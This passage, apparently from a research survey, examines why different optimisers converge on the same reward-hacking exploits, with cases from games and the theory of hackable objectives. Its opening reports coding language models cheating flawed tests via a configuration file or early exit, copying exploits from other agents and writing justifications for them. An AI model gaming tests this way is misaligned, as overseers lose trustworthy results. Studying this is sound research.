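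The contrast between the two sets suggests that models are more likely to converge on the same exploit when the prompt lists exploits than when the models learned about them in earlier training. But the two sets also differed in other ways, any of which could have affected which exploit the models ended up using. The runs with a descriptive prompt began from the developers' finished chat models, generated 16 answers to each problem and had no penalty for moving away from the starting model. The other runs began from the base models, generated 32 answers and had a small penalty.

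Still, the results suggest that even if public documents give models from every company the same set of possible tricks, a model may prefer one trick to another. The prompt described all three exploits, but no model used the always-equal object as its main one. The early exit was much simpler, and Gemma's version usually replaced the entire solution with a single command.

### When one agent copies another

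Two agents that use the same exploit may not have found it independently. Hu and colleagues tested this with agents that they hadn't trained on the flawed test. They gave these agents some of the programs that their cheating models had written for other tasks. Many of these agents were much more powerful than the models whose code they saw.

Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 84.9 percent of its own submissions and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 76.5 percent when given ten examples from Qwen-14B, which mostly used the configuration file. Their rates were 18.6 and 14.7 percent with ten examples from Gemma, which mostly used the early exit. GPT-5.5 cheated in less than 1 percent of submissions with either set of examples. The newer Claude Opus 5 copied less than Opus 4.7, cheating in 17.4 percent of submissions with the Qwen-14B examples and 12.1 percent with the Gemma examples.

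Some agents kept passing the exploit on after the original cheating model had left. In these tests, each new agent saw only programs by the agent before it, and the tasks were hard enough that honest solutions were scarce. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the early exit more often as the chain went on, and its programs contained more frequent and more persuasive justifications for it.

Agents that share code, notes or plans during a test can copy exploits from one another. If models from several companies work on one project and all use the same configuration file, one model may have discovered the exploit and the others copied it. Hu and colleagues suggest that the configuration file spread more easily than the early exit because it looks like a reusable part of the testing software, whereas an exit command has no obvious connection with solving the task.

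## Why would unrelated optimisers arrive at the same exploit?

Copying can't explain why evolved creatures and trained walkers in two separate simulators both fell over instead of walking. The exploit may score higher than anything else, or it may be easier to find than the intended solution. Intermediate rewards may lead up to it. It may also be a kind of behaviour that scores well under most objectives. These four mechanisms can work together, but they lead to different predictions about which optimisers will find the same exploit and what will happen if they search longer.

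### The exploit scores highest

Take a boat race similar to CoastRunners. Finishing takes 50 steps and pays 300 points once. The boat can also circle a lagoon for ever and collect 12 points every 10 steps. Reinforcement-learning algorithms usually discount later rewards, which means multiplying a reward that arrives after $t$ steps by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1. Finishing is then worth $300\gamma^{50}$, and circling is worth

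$$12\,(\gamma^{10} + \gamma^{20} + \gamma^{30} + \dots) = \frac{12\,\gamma^{10}}{1-\gamma^{10}}.$$

| Discount $\gamma$ | Value of finishing | Value of circling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.5 | 6.4 |
| 0.99 | 181.5 | 113.5 |
| 0.999 | 285.4 | 1,193.4 |

Finishing is the better policy only if the discount factor lies between about 0.941 and 0.995. Above that range, the endless small rewards are worth more than the single large one, while below it the finish is so far off that the first few targets are worth more.

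The discount therefore acts as part of the objective. If one algorithm uses 0.99 and finishes while another uses 0.999 and circles, they behave differently because they are solving different problems. The length of a run can have the same effect. An evolution strategy often has no discount and adds up the points in each run. Circling earns 1.2 points per step, so it outscores finishing in any run longer than 250 steps.

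Once the discount and the run length match, every optimiser that can find the best policy will make the same choice, however it searches. The preference-training methods, for example, share an optimum. This agreement should grow as optimisers improve, and an exploit may appear only when the search becomes strong enough. Skalse and colleagues mention a half-cheetah that learned to cartwheel and outperformed earlier half-cheetahs by so much that it broke the simulator.

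This explanation works only if the exploit outscores the intended behaviour. OpenAI reported that it did in CoastRunners, but the Road Runner exploit does so only while the agent is still bad at the second level.

### The exploit is easier to hit

An optimiser can also return an exploit because the exploit is more common than the intended solution among the candidates it tries. Suppose a random candidate has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the exploit and a 1 in 10 million chance of being the intended solution. A search that tries 100,000 random candidates has a 99.995 percent chance of finding the exploit but only a 1 percent chance of finding the intended solution. It will usually return the exploit, even if the intended solution scores far higher.

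More search reverses this result. The chance of having found the intended solution is 63 percent after 10 million candidates and over 99 percent after 50 million. If the intended solution scores higher than the exploit, the exploit then disappears from the results. An exploit that scores highest becomes more common with more search, so a longer run can help to tell the two explanations apart.

These numbers apply only to random sampling. An evolution strategy or a policy gradient generates candidates differently and might find the intended solution more often. For unrelated optimisers to arrive at the same exploit, it has to be more common than the intended solution among the candidates each one generates. Research on *simplicity bias* suggests one reason this could happen.

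Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, studied systems that turn an input into an output, such as the rules by which a sequence of RNA folds into a shape. They measured the complexity of an output $x$ by how well a standard compression method could shorten its description. If someone picks inputs at random, the probability of getting $x$ has the approximate upper bound

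$$P(x) \lesssim 2^{-a\tilde K(x) - b},$$

where $\tilde K(x)$ is the measured complexity and $a$ and $b$ are constants for the system. When $a$ is 1, making an output 10 bits more complex lowers the bound by a factor of about 1,000, which is the ratio between the exploit and the intended solution in the example above. For RNA sequences of 55 letters, $a$ was 0.32, so the same factor takes about 31 bits. Fewer than 0.1 percent of the possible RNA shapes accounted for half of all sequences.

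This is only an upper bound, so a simple output can still be rare. It also compares single outputs, so complex outputs may still be more common in total because there may be many more of them.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested whether a similar bias affects what trained neural networks learn. They trained between 10,000 and a million networks per experiment, each from a new random starting point, until the network classified every training example correctly. They counted two networks as having learned the same function if their labels matched on every test example. They then compared how often training found each function with how often it would appear among networks with random parameters that fit the training data. Finding such networks by random sampling would have taken far too long, so they estimated the second frequency with an approximation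 that is exact for infinitely wide networks.

The two sets of probabilities matched closely across several network designs and datasets. The match held for ordinary stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training a network, and for four variants of it. Under random sampling, some functions were hundreds of orders of magnitude more probable than others, and training mostly found functions from the tiny fraction that were most probable. The choice of optimiser made a small but measurable difference. If some functions occupy nearly all of the parameter space that fits the data, almost any method of searching that space will find them.

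This is good evidence that two very different search methods can arrive at the same solution. But the tasks were to sort examples into two classes, and none of the solutions was an exploit. The training data also stayed fixed, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent's behaviour determines what it experiences. An early habit can therefore keep the agent away from much of the environment.

Researchers also disagree about how much of the bias comes from the network itself. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) argues that neural networks meet Dingle and colleagues' conditions for simplicity bias. A survey, *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), describes the rival view that gradient-based training is itself biased towards solutions that generalise well. Mingard and colleagues themselves cite a study that found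 larger differences between trained and randomly sampled networks when it didn't rely on the infinite-width approximation. Researchers were still debating the question in 2025, when the theoretical study *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* appeared.

If a bias towards certain solutions comes from the network, evolution and gradient descent should favour the same solutions when they adjust the same network, and program search may favour others. If the bias comes from gradient descent, the solutions found by gradient-based methods should resemble one another more than they resemble those found by evolution.

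It's harder to say whether exploits are simple enough to benefit from simplicity bias. Gemma's one-command exploit of a flawed programming test is clearly simple enough, but the treasure room curse in Montezuma's Revenge requires a specific sequence of actions.

Another problem with applying the bound to games is that it assumes the system's rules are much simpler than its outputs. Dingle and colleagues tested a system that breaks this condition, a 32-by-32 grid of random numbers that converts one string of bits into another. A few outputs were again far more common than the rest, but they weren't the simple ones, because the outcome depended on the particular numbers in the grid. A game with hand-built levels may be more like this grid than like RNA. In CoastRunners, the exploit of circling the lagoon may be easy to find because of where the designers put the lagoon, whether or not the exploit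 is simple to describe. *Exploring simplicity bias in 1D dynamical systems* (2024) notes that researchers still don't fully understand which systems have the bias.

### Intermediate rewards lead up to the exploit

Many optimisers improve a policy in small steps and keep the changes that raise the score. In the boat race with a discount of 0.99, finishing is the best policy, but such an optimiser could still learn to circle. The first lap of the lagoon earns 10.9 points, the second adds 9.8 and the third adds 8.9, so each small improvement in steering brings some reward. A boat that heads for the finish and stops after 40 steps earns nothing. Once the boat can circle reliably, leaving the lagoon lowers its score unless it gets all the way to the finish, so the optimiser stays at 113.5 points even though finishing would score 181.5.

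Policy gradients track individual actions and evolution strategies track only total scores, but both build on small improvements, so both could get stuck in the lagoon. Best-of-n sampling doesn't build on small improvements, because intermediate rewards add to an answer's total score but can't guide the next draw. If best-of-n also finds the exploit, there must be another reason, such as the exploit being common in the model's answers.

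Several cases from earlier sections fit this pattern. Sims's creatures scored a little more with each increase in height, while half-learned walking probably earned them almost nothing. In the StarCraft challenge, agents used different exploits depending on whether they were rewarded for each bit of damage. But none of the researchers varied the intermediate rewards and the optimiser separately, so these cases don't show how much of the agreement between optimisers comes from the rewards.

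A standard technique, potential shaping, would allow a cleaner test. Researchers assign a number $\Phi(s)$ to every situation $s$, for example minus the distance left to the finish. Each time the boat moves from $s$ to a new situation $s'$, they add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to its reward. When we add up these extra rewards with the discount, all the intermediate terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0).$$

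(If the race can end, $\Phi$ has to be zero at the end, as it is here.) The total depends only on the starting situation $s_0$, so every policy gains the same amount and their ranking doesn't change. But the boat now gets some reward as soon as it moves towards the finish. If several optimisers circle before this change and finish after it, intermediate rewards were responsible for the exploit. If finishing wasn't the best policy to begin with, strong optimisers should keep circling.

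### The behaviour pays under most objectives

The mechanisms so far concern one objective at a time. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, asked what a decision procedure tends to do across many objectives. In their simplest example, Pac-Man can go left and die, or go right and get either a cherry or an apple. Suppose these three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 points in some order. Each of the six possible orders is a different objective. Death is worth the most in only two of them, so a player who maximises points stays alive under the other four.

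Turner and Tadepalli prove the result for any procedure they call retargetable, whether or not it maximises. Let $A$ and $B$ be two sets of outcomes, such as dying and staying alive. A procedure is retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if, whenever an objective makes it more likely to choose $A$ than $B$, there are $n$ ways of swapping the values of the outcomes that make it more likely to choose $B$. The new objectives must be permissible, and no two can be the same, even if they come from different starting objectives. Each objective that favours $A$ therefore has $n$ of its own that favour $B$, so among all the rearrangements of any set of values, at least $n$ times as many favour $B$ as favour $A$. In the Pac-Man example, $n$ is 2.

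Very different procedures meet the condition, including choosing the best outcome, choosing the worst, choosing each outcome with a probability that grows exponentially with its value, and accepting any outcome above a threshold. Drawing $k$ outcomes at random and keeping the best also qualifies. A procedure that always chooses death, whatever the objective, does not meet the condition.

This is the closest thing to a general theorem about convergence between unrelated optimisers, but it doesn't cover exploits specifically. It describes a tendency that holds across objectives. An exploit depends on one particular objective and on what its designers wanted, and the theorem doesn't include an intended goal.

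For a narrow exploit, the theorem can even imply that most scoring rules would lead optimisers away from it. If a boat race has five possible outcomes, one of which is circling the lagoon, there are 120 ways to assign five different values to them, and circling is the best outcome in only 24. All the procedures on Turner and Tadepalli's list would probably avoid circling if the assignment were chosen at random. They might still circle under the real scoring rule, because it happens to be one of the 24.

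The theorem is more relevant to behaviours that keep many outcomes reachable, such as staying alive in a game. If the designers wanted the agent to stop at some point, carrying on could count as an exploit, and most objectives would favour carrying on. Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable systems to gain and keep power for this reason, but they say that extending their theorem to trained agents in the real world is speculative.

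The argument also depends on the optimisers. In the theorem's version of best-of-n, each draw is equally likely to produce any outcome. A language model gives some answers much more often than others, and this can outweigh the effect of having more outcomes on one side. An optimiser must also be able to reach the outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli argue that DQN can't be retargeted to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, because it never gets out and never receives any reward from other rooms. (A similar agent did reach a second room in experiments by Bellemare and colleagues, so "never" is slightly too strong.) Turner and Tadepalli consider Go-Explore much easier to retarget because it explores much more of the game.

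| Reason for agreement | Optimisers that should agree | Effect of more search | A change that should end the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exploit scores highest | Any that can find the best policy | They agree more | Paying more for the intended behaviour |
| The exploit is easier to hit | Those that try candidates in similar proportions | The intended solution replaces the exploit, if it scores higher | A different starting model or a different kind of candidate |
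| Intermediate rewards lead up to it | Those that build on small improvements | Little, once they are stuck | Rewarding progress towards the intended goal |
| The behaviour pays under most objectives | Those that respond to changes in the objective and can reach the outcomes | They agree more as they explore further | Removing the options that the behaviour keeps open |

### Does every imperfect objective have an exploit?

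All these mechanisms assume that there is an exploit to find. Skalse and colleagues proved that there nearly always is, under a strict definition that counts any case where the proxy reward ranks one policy above another and the intended reward ranks them the other way round. Their theorem applies when the available policies include an *open set*, which roughly means that the agent can make every action slightly more or less likely. On such a set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the intended reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value.

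The cleaning robot shows why random choices matter so much. An objective that counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen was safe when the robot couldn't choose at random. Once it can, one policy might clean the kitchen every time and the attic 90 percent of the time, while another cleans only the attic, every time.

| Policy | Objective | Intended goal |
|---|---|---|
| Attic 90 percent of the time, kitchen always | 0.9 | 1.9 |
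| Attic always | 1 | 1 |

Switching from the first row to the second raises the objective but lowers the value to the owner, so the objective is hackable.

The general proof relies on a simple fact about expected reward. Let $F_\pi(s,a)$ be the expected number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in situation $s$, with later visits discounted. The value of the policy is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F_\pi(s,a),$$

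where $R(s,a)$ is the reward for that action. We can think of the objective's rewards and the intended goal's rewards as two arrows, $R_1$ and $R_2$, in a space with one dimension for each pair of situation and action. (Strictly, only the parts of the arrows along directions in which a policy can change its visits matter.) If the arrows have an angle $\theta$ between them, we can shift the visits a little in the direction

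$$v = \frac{R_1}{|R_1|} - \frac{R_2}{|R_2|}.$$

The objective then rises in proportion to $|R_1|(1-\cos\theta)$, while the intended goal falls in proportion to $|R_2|(1-\cos\theta)$. This happens unless the arrows point in exactly the same direction, in which case both rewards rank all the policies identically. Limiting the agent to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help, because those sets still leave room for small changes.

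With a finite list of policies, safe imperfect objectives do exist. Skalse and colleagues proved this too, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that their theorem also requires that the policies' visit counts not all lie on a single line. If the counts do lie on one line, any objective that distinguishes between the policies ranks them either in the same order as the intended goal or in the reverse order, and the reverse order is hackable.

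*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the theory to errors in the environment. An agent may train in a simulator whose predictions of what each action will do are slightly wrong. The paper calls the simulator *exploitable* if one policy does better than another in the simulator but worse in reality. With an open set of policies, exploitability is again unavoidable unless the simulator and reality rank every policy identically, or one of them makes all policies equally good. The original proof doesn't carry over, because expected reward isn't a linear function of the simulator's predictions. The new proof compares how a policy's value in the simulator and its value in reality change as the policy changes, and it covers Skalse and colleagues' theorem as a special case. For finite lists of policies, however, the conditions that guarantee a safe imperfect objective don't guarantee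 a safe imperfect simulator.

The paper gives a partial guarantee as well, for exploits above a chosen size. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the simulator's probabilities for the next situation are wrong by at most $\delta$ in total. Then there is no pair of policies where one is better by more than $\varepsilon$ in the simulator and the other by more than $\varepsilon$ in reality, as long as

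$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \le \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

The left side is roughly the number of steps the agent looks ahead. When $\varepsilon$ is 1, the right side simplifies to $1 + 1/\sqrt{\delta}$. A simulator with a 1 percent error is therefore safe in this sense for about 11 steps, or a discount of at most 0.909. With a discount of 0.99, the agent looks about 100 steps ahead, so the error has to be below about 0.01 percent. Beyond the limit, a large exploit is possible but not certain.

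These theorems help to explain why reward hacking is possible in so many tasks, but they don't explain convergence, because they don't address which policies each optimiser can find. The reversal they guarantee may involve policies that no search would reach. Skalse and colleagues point out that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, even if doing so would be a policy that scores low on the objective and has high value to people. In the sampling example, an exploit with a probability of 1 in 10,000 and one with a probability of 1 in 10 billion both exist, but a search of 100,000 candidates has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding the rarer one.

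Experiments confirm that optimisers don't always find the exploits that exist. Skalse and colleagues describe a study in which Pan and co-workers deliberately built imperfect objectives for several environments. Optimising them led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. The other four objectives were probably hackable too, although the theorem covers only environments with finitely many situations and actions.

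### What the no-free-lunch theorems leave open

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, cover every possible way of assigning scores to a finite set of candidates. If every assignment counts equally, all search methods that never try the same candidate twice perform equally well on average. The scores of the candidates already tried give no information about the rest, so no strategy for choosing the next one can help. This result might seem to rule out any general tendency for optimisers to find the same thing.

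This result concerns average performance over all objectives. On any single objective, one method can do much better than another, and two methods can reach the same solution. Suppose that 1,000 candidates have random scores and that two searches each try 100 of them, chosen independently. The chance that both find the best candidate is 1 in 100. If a shared bias leads both searches to the same 100 candidates, the chance rises to 1 in 10. If both try all 1,000, they are certain to find it.

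With random scores and a limited budget, only shared search biases can make two searches agree more often than they would by chance. Real objectives are far from random. In a boat race, steering slightly better usually earns a slightly higher score, and a policy that reaches one target is often close to a policy that reaches two. Different optimisers can therefore follow the same small improvements in score. The no-free-lunch theorems don't determine whether those improvements lead to finishing the race or to circling the lagoon for points.

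## When do optimisers miss an exploit that another one finds?

Two optimisers can work on the same objective in the same environment and find different exploits. Their search methods may explain the difference, but one may also have started with better skills, trained a larger network, run for longer or just been lucky. The Atari game Q*bert, in which the player hops between the platforms of a pyramid, shows how hard it can be to tell luck from a real difference between optimisers.

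### A million-point bug in Q*bert

Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained networks to play Q*bert with two evolution strategies: their own simple one and OpenAI's. Besides the trick of luring an enemy off the edge, the simple strategy found a bug the researchers couldn't explain. The network finishes the first level and then jumps from platform to platform, apparently at random. The platforms start to blink and the game adds points until the score is close to a million, without moving on to the second level.

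The researchers ran each strategy three times, for ten hours on 400 processors, and tested each final network in 30 games.

| Run | Simple strategy: average score (spread) | OpenAI's strategy: average score (spread) |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 263,242 (433,050) | 12,775 (0) |
| Second | 16,673 (6) | 5,075 (0) |
| Third | 5,137 (4,094) | 4,300 (0) |

The best network's scores had such a large spread because it didn't always trigger the bug. It scored low in 22 of its 30 games. Eight games of about 980,000 points and 22 of a few thousand would produce almost exactly the average and spread in the table. Only the starting conditions varied between games, by up to 30 idle steps.

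This is weak evidence that the two strategies differ in their ability to find the bug. Only one of the three runs of the simple strategy ended with a network that used it. If OpenAI's strategy also found the bug in a third of its runs, a set of three runs would all miss it about 30 percent of the time.

The strategies weight altered networks differently, which could matter. At each step, the simple strategy takes a weighted average of the best 50 of 798 altered networks, giving the top one about 8 percent of the weight. OpenAI's strategy uses the ranks of all the altered networks, giving the top one only about 0.25 percent. A single network that happened to find the bug would have more influence under the simple strategy, but nobody has tested whether this explains the result.

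Training time mattered too. None of the three networks from the simple strategy averaged more than 8,000 points after the first two hours, so the bug showed up in the results only later.

There seems to be no later report of another algorithm finding either Q*bert exploit. A score near a million would stand out in a table of results, so the lack of reports is mild evidence that other algorithms haven't found the bug. But an agent that lures enemies off the edge could easily go unnoticed unless someone watched it play.

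Repeated runs of Asteroids give a clearer comparison. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* tested Rainbow, a value-based algorithm, against a modified version called Rainbow-IQN. Rainbow-IQN learned to keep the game going indefinitely in all five of its runs, and Rainbow did so in none. The researchers chose games for repeated runs partly because the first runs had differed, so it's fairer to leave those first runs out. That leaves four runs of each algorithm. If the choice of algorithm made no difference, there would be a 1 in 70 chance that all four remaining successes came from Rainbow-IQN. Playing indefinitely may be a skill rather than an exploit, but the example shows that a small change to an algorithm can affect what it reliably finds.

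### Exploits that only capable agents reach

Some bugs stay hidden because no agent plays well enough to encounter them. *First return, then explore* reports that no earlier algorithm had come close to the million points that trigger the score overflow in Montezuma's Revenge. Rainbow had already run into the same kind of error in Asterix. The paper also describes a bug that stops a player on the last life from entering the next level. One version of Go-Explore had learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards, so it often reached the treasure room with no lives to spare and got stuck there. The bug in the middle room of Montezuma's Revenge was undocumented until Mhammedi and Cohan found it in 2026.

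An agent can miss an exploit because it doesn't survive long enough to reach it. Something similar happened in *Using Reinforcement Learning for Load Testing of Video Games* (2022), where researchers added performance bugs to two games. An agent that acted at random rarely found the bugs in 1,000 games, partly because it lost so quickly, while trained agents found them more often. Finding these bugs was not an exploit, because the researchers wanted agents to find them and designed one agent's reward to make it look for them.

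Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt studied capability more systematically in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They wrote nine flawed objectives across four environments and trained networks of different sizes on each. The largest had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the environment.

| Environment | Flawed objectives | Led to poor results on the intended goal | Sudden change as networks grew |
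|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic simulator | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Epidemic simulator | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Atari game Riverraid | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Insulin treatment simulator | 1 | 1 | 0 |

One of the sudden changes happened in a task where networks controlled a car joining a highway. The designers wanted short journeys, but the objective rewarded a high average speed. Smaller networks merged their car into the traffic, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks avoided slowing the traffic by stopping their car on the ramp so that it never merged.

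In a made-up example, this raises the average speed but also lengthens the average journey time. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway, one is on the ramp, and each has a kilometre to go. If the car merges, all 21 drive at 20 metres per second, and every journey takes 50 seconds. If it stays on the ramp for a ten-minute trial, the others can drive at 25 metres per second. The average speed rises to 23.8 metres per second, but the average journey now takes at least 67 seconds.

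It's odd that small networks missed this exploit, because braking and staying put is such a simple policy. Pan and colleagues' example of acceptable behaviour for this objective came from a network with a single layer of four units, and even that should be enough to produce constant braking. Network size therefore probably affected which policies training found, not only which ones the network could represent.

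In the epidemic simulator, the objective left out the political consequences of restrictions. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before the public could see signs of an outbreak. This kept both infections and restrictions low on average, but it would have been unpopular. The insulin simulator showed no sudden change. Larger networks reduced the patient's risk but used so much insulin that the treatment cost more, even allowing for the emergency visits it prevented.

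Pan and colleagues also varied three other aspects of capability, with less dramatic results. When cars had finer control over their acceleration, their score on the objective stayed about the same but their performance on the intended goal fell. More testing for infections had a similar, smaller effect in the epidemic simulator. In Riverraid, where the player flies a plane along a river, one objective put too little weight on smooth flying. Longer training at first improved both scores, then made performance on the intended goal worse. Pan and colleagues' summary, which relies mainly on network size, lists this objective as harmless. Researchers who vary only one aspect of capability can therefore miss a flaw that would appear if they varied another.

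Greater capability doesn't always lead to more exploits. Another Riverraid objective rewarded agents for staying alive without shooting, while the intended goal was a high game score. Larger networks flew better, which improved both their reward and their score. But some agents found a bug that halts the plane at the start of the level while the simulator keeps running, which made it easy to survive without shooting. Other agents trained with the same algorithm on the same objective didn't use the bug.

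These experiments used only one algorithm in each environment, so they can't show how two different algorithms would compare. They do show that agents trained with the same algorithm can differ as much as agents trained with unrelated ones.

### A hallucinated Oracle in NetHack

One standard task in the dungeon game NetHack gives an agent a reward of 50 for reaching the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. Agents so rarely get that far that the reward alone gives them almost nothing to learn from.

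In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) added a second reward to guide the agent. They had Llama 2, a language model, compare pairs of messages from the game and pick the better one in each pair. They trained a reward model on these choices to give points for promising messages, such as one announcing that a door had opened. They then used PPO to train the agent on a weighted sum of these points and the task's own reward.

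Their paper gives the agent's success rate as about 30 percent, while Dharna and colleagues put it at 40 percent. Either figure would have been a breakthrough if the successes had been real, but the agent almost never left the first level. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, then killed and ate it. Eating yellow mold causes hallucinations, which make monsters look like other characters. The agent then approached another monster and didn't attack it, even if attacked first. If the agent lived long enough, the monster eventually looked like the Oracle. The task's software checked only the appearance of nearby characters, so it recorded a success.

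An agent trained on the task's reward alone didn't find this exploit, and agents with a standard bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations made no progress on the task. According to Dharna and colleagues, the researchers suspect that the language model's preferences led the agent to explore further and encounter rarer parts of the game. This is plausible, because the exploit needs several unusual steps and the task gives no reward until the last one.

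But a more powerful search can't be the whole explanation, because a change of wording was enough to switch one method from an exploit to the intended solution. When Klissarov and colleagues reworded their instructions to Llama 2 while keeping almost the same meaning, the new agent went down the dungeon to find the real Oracle. In a separate test that ignored any success during a hallucination, agents trained with Motif still did well, though they succeeded less often. The method could therefore find both the exploit and the intended solution.

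It's also debatable whether the two agents had the same objective. The language model's reward was meant to help the agent explore, so it could count as part of the search method. But PPO maximised the sum of both rewards, so the agent had a different objective from one trained on the task's reward alone. Klissarov and colleagues emphasise that two rewards can lead to an exploit when an agent optimises them together, even if each leads to acceptable behaviour on its own.

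### A fake crafting table in Minecraft

The two Minecraft agents that OpenAI trained are a simpler case because they differed mainly in their starting model. The glitch occurs when a player clicks an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory before the ingredients move into place. The item then appears in the inventory and earns the reward, but the agent can't use it.

This matters most for the crafting table, which a player needs to make a wooden pickaxe and then better tools. A fake table earns the same immediate reward as a real one and saves effort, but it blocks the later rewards. Let $c$ be the value of the effort saved, $R$ the later rewards that a real table makes possible, and $q$ the chance that the agent goes on to earn them. Making a real table is better only if

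$$qR > c.$$

If $R$ is 10 and $c$ is 0.1, the agent's chance $q$ of continuing successfully must be more than 1 percent. An agent that started from the general model of human play might well have a lower chance than that. The other agent's starting model had extra training on early play, when people make tables and simple tools, so its $q$ was probably higher. Dharna and colleagues similarly suggest that an agent will drop the glitch once it can reach the later rewards often enough.

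The second agent may therefore have found the glitch and abandoned it, or never found it, and its final behaviour would look the same in both cases.

Building the intended way to play into an agent can also make it less useful for finding bugs. *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a scripted agent that followed its navigation system and missed a shortcut in the map. It argues that reinforcement-learning agents are good at finding exploits because they start with no assumptions about how people are supposed to play.

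### Rewards tuned to one algorithm

Designers often adjust a reward until their own agent behaves well. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement-learning practitioners and found that 92 percent had used trial and error to design their latest reward. The paper also tested whether a reward that suits one algorithm suits others.

The environment is a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps and should be hungry for as few of them as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty. The designer chooses four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not.

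An obvious exploit is to stay at the water. One expert gave the agent 0.5 points per step for being hungry but not thirsty, and 1 point for being neither. This reward worked as intended when the food and water were in adjacent corners, three steps apart. When they were nine steps apart, the best policy was to stay hungry and keep collecting the 0.5 points. The agent has about a 73 percent chance of walking three steps without becoming thirsty, but only a 39 percent chance of walking nine. As in CoastRunners, the layout helped determine whether the exploit was worthwhile.

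Booth and colleagues tested 107 rewards written by experts with four algorithms. They counted the steps that agents spent fed over 5,000 training games, out of a possible million. With one reward, agents trained with Double DQN, a value-based algorithm, averaged 232,055 fed steps, while agents trained with A2C, a policy-gradient method that also estimates values, averaged 107 fed steps.

This was the most extreme contrast between the two algorithms, so some of it was probably luck. When the researchers ran another 30 tests, the confidence intervals were centred on about 139,000 steps for Double DQN and 15,000 for A2C, a smaller but still clear difference. The reward gave 0.2 points for each step spent hungry but not thirsty, so the A2C agents may have stayed at the water, but you can't tell from a low score whether they did that or failed to learn.

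In general, how well a reward worked with one algorithm did little to predict how well it worked with another. PPO and A2C were the most similar, but even they would rank two rewards in the same order only about 62 percent of the time. For A2C and Double DQN, the figure was about 50 percent, no better than chance. Some of this disagreement must be noise, because each score was an average of only ten runs.

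The settings of a single algorithm also mattered. With another reward, lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 raised the number of fed steps over 2,000 games from about 13,000 to 94,000.

The researchers also gave 30 experts an hour each to train the best agent they could. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easiest layouts, 15 had tried an earlier reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. With Double DQN, one expert's early reward produced 138,092 fed steps, while the final choice produced 1,031.

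All these results come from one small environment, and most of the failures may not be exploits. The results still show why a designer who sees no exploit with one algorithm can't assume the reward is safe with others. The designer may have adjusted the reward until that algorithm avoided the problem.

### What determines an optimiser's reach

An optimiser ends up with an exploit only if it comes across the exploit and then keeps it. Suppose each attempt has a probability $p$ of hitting the exploit, a run makes $n$ attempts, and the optimiser keeps the exploit with probability $k$ once it has found it. The chance that the run ends with the exploit is then

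$$k\left(1-(1-p)^n\right).$$

This is a simplification, because $p$ changes as an agent learns. But it separates the factors that affect an optimiser's reach.

| Factor | Main effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration method | Changes $p$ | The language model's preferences led a NetHack agent to rare situations |
| Starting point | Changes $p$ and $k$ | Extra training on early play kept a Minecraft agent from relying on a glitch |
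| Capability | Changes $p$, and sometimes $k$ | Larger networks stopped their car on the highway ramp |
| Budget | Sets $n$ | The Q*bert bug appeared only after the first two hours |
| Randomness | Makes runs differ even when $p$, $n$ and $k$ are the same | One of three Q*bert runs ended with the bug |

An exploit can also lower an agent's chance of finding a better one. In the Atari game Bank Heist, bonuses reappear when the player changes level. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* reports that an agent quickly learned to collect the same bonus repeatedly and did so for the rest of its training. Agents got stuck in similar loops in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham. An agent in such a loop sees little of the rest of the game, so $p$ is close to zero for any exploit elsewhere.

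Several of these factors can differ at once. Evolution found gaits that never appeared with TRPO, which suggests a difference in exploration, but the coding agents that preferred different loopholes also differed in training and capability. Randomness complicates every comparison. If an exploit appears in a third of runs, eight runs are needed to bring the chance of missing it below 5 percent. Even after a successful run, one test game may not reveal the exploit. The network that found the Q*bert bug would fail to show it in about 73 percent of games.

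## What does agreement between optimisers show about the objective?

When only one of two optimisers finds an exploit, it may have done so by luck. Luck is a less likely explanation when dissimilar optimisers find the same exploit. Their agreement suggests that the task, meaning the objective and the environment, is responsible. This evidence is stronger if they would have been unlikely to agree for any other reason.

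Suppose one optimiser has found an exploit, and there are two equally likely explanations. The first is that the task makes the exploit easy to find, so any competent optimiser has, say, an 80 percent chance of finding it. The second is that a peculiar habit led the optimiser to the exploit, and an optimiser without that habit has only a 10 percent chance. If an unrelated optimiser also finds the exploit, the first explanation becomes eight times as likely as the second, with a probability of 89 percent. If the unrelated optimiser misses it, the probability of the first explanation falls to 18 percent.

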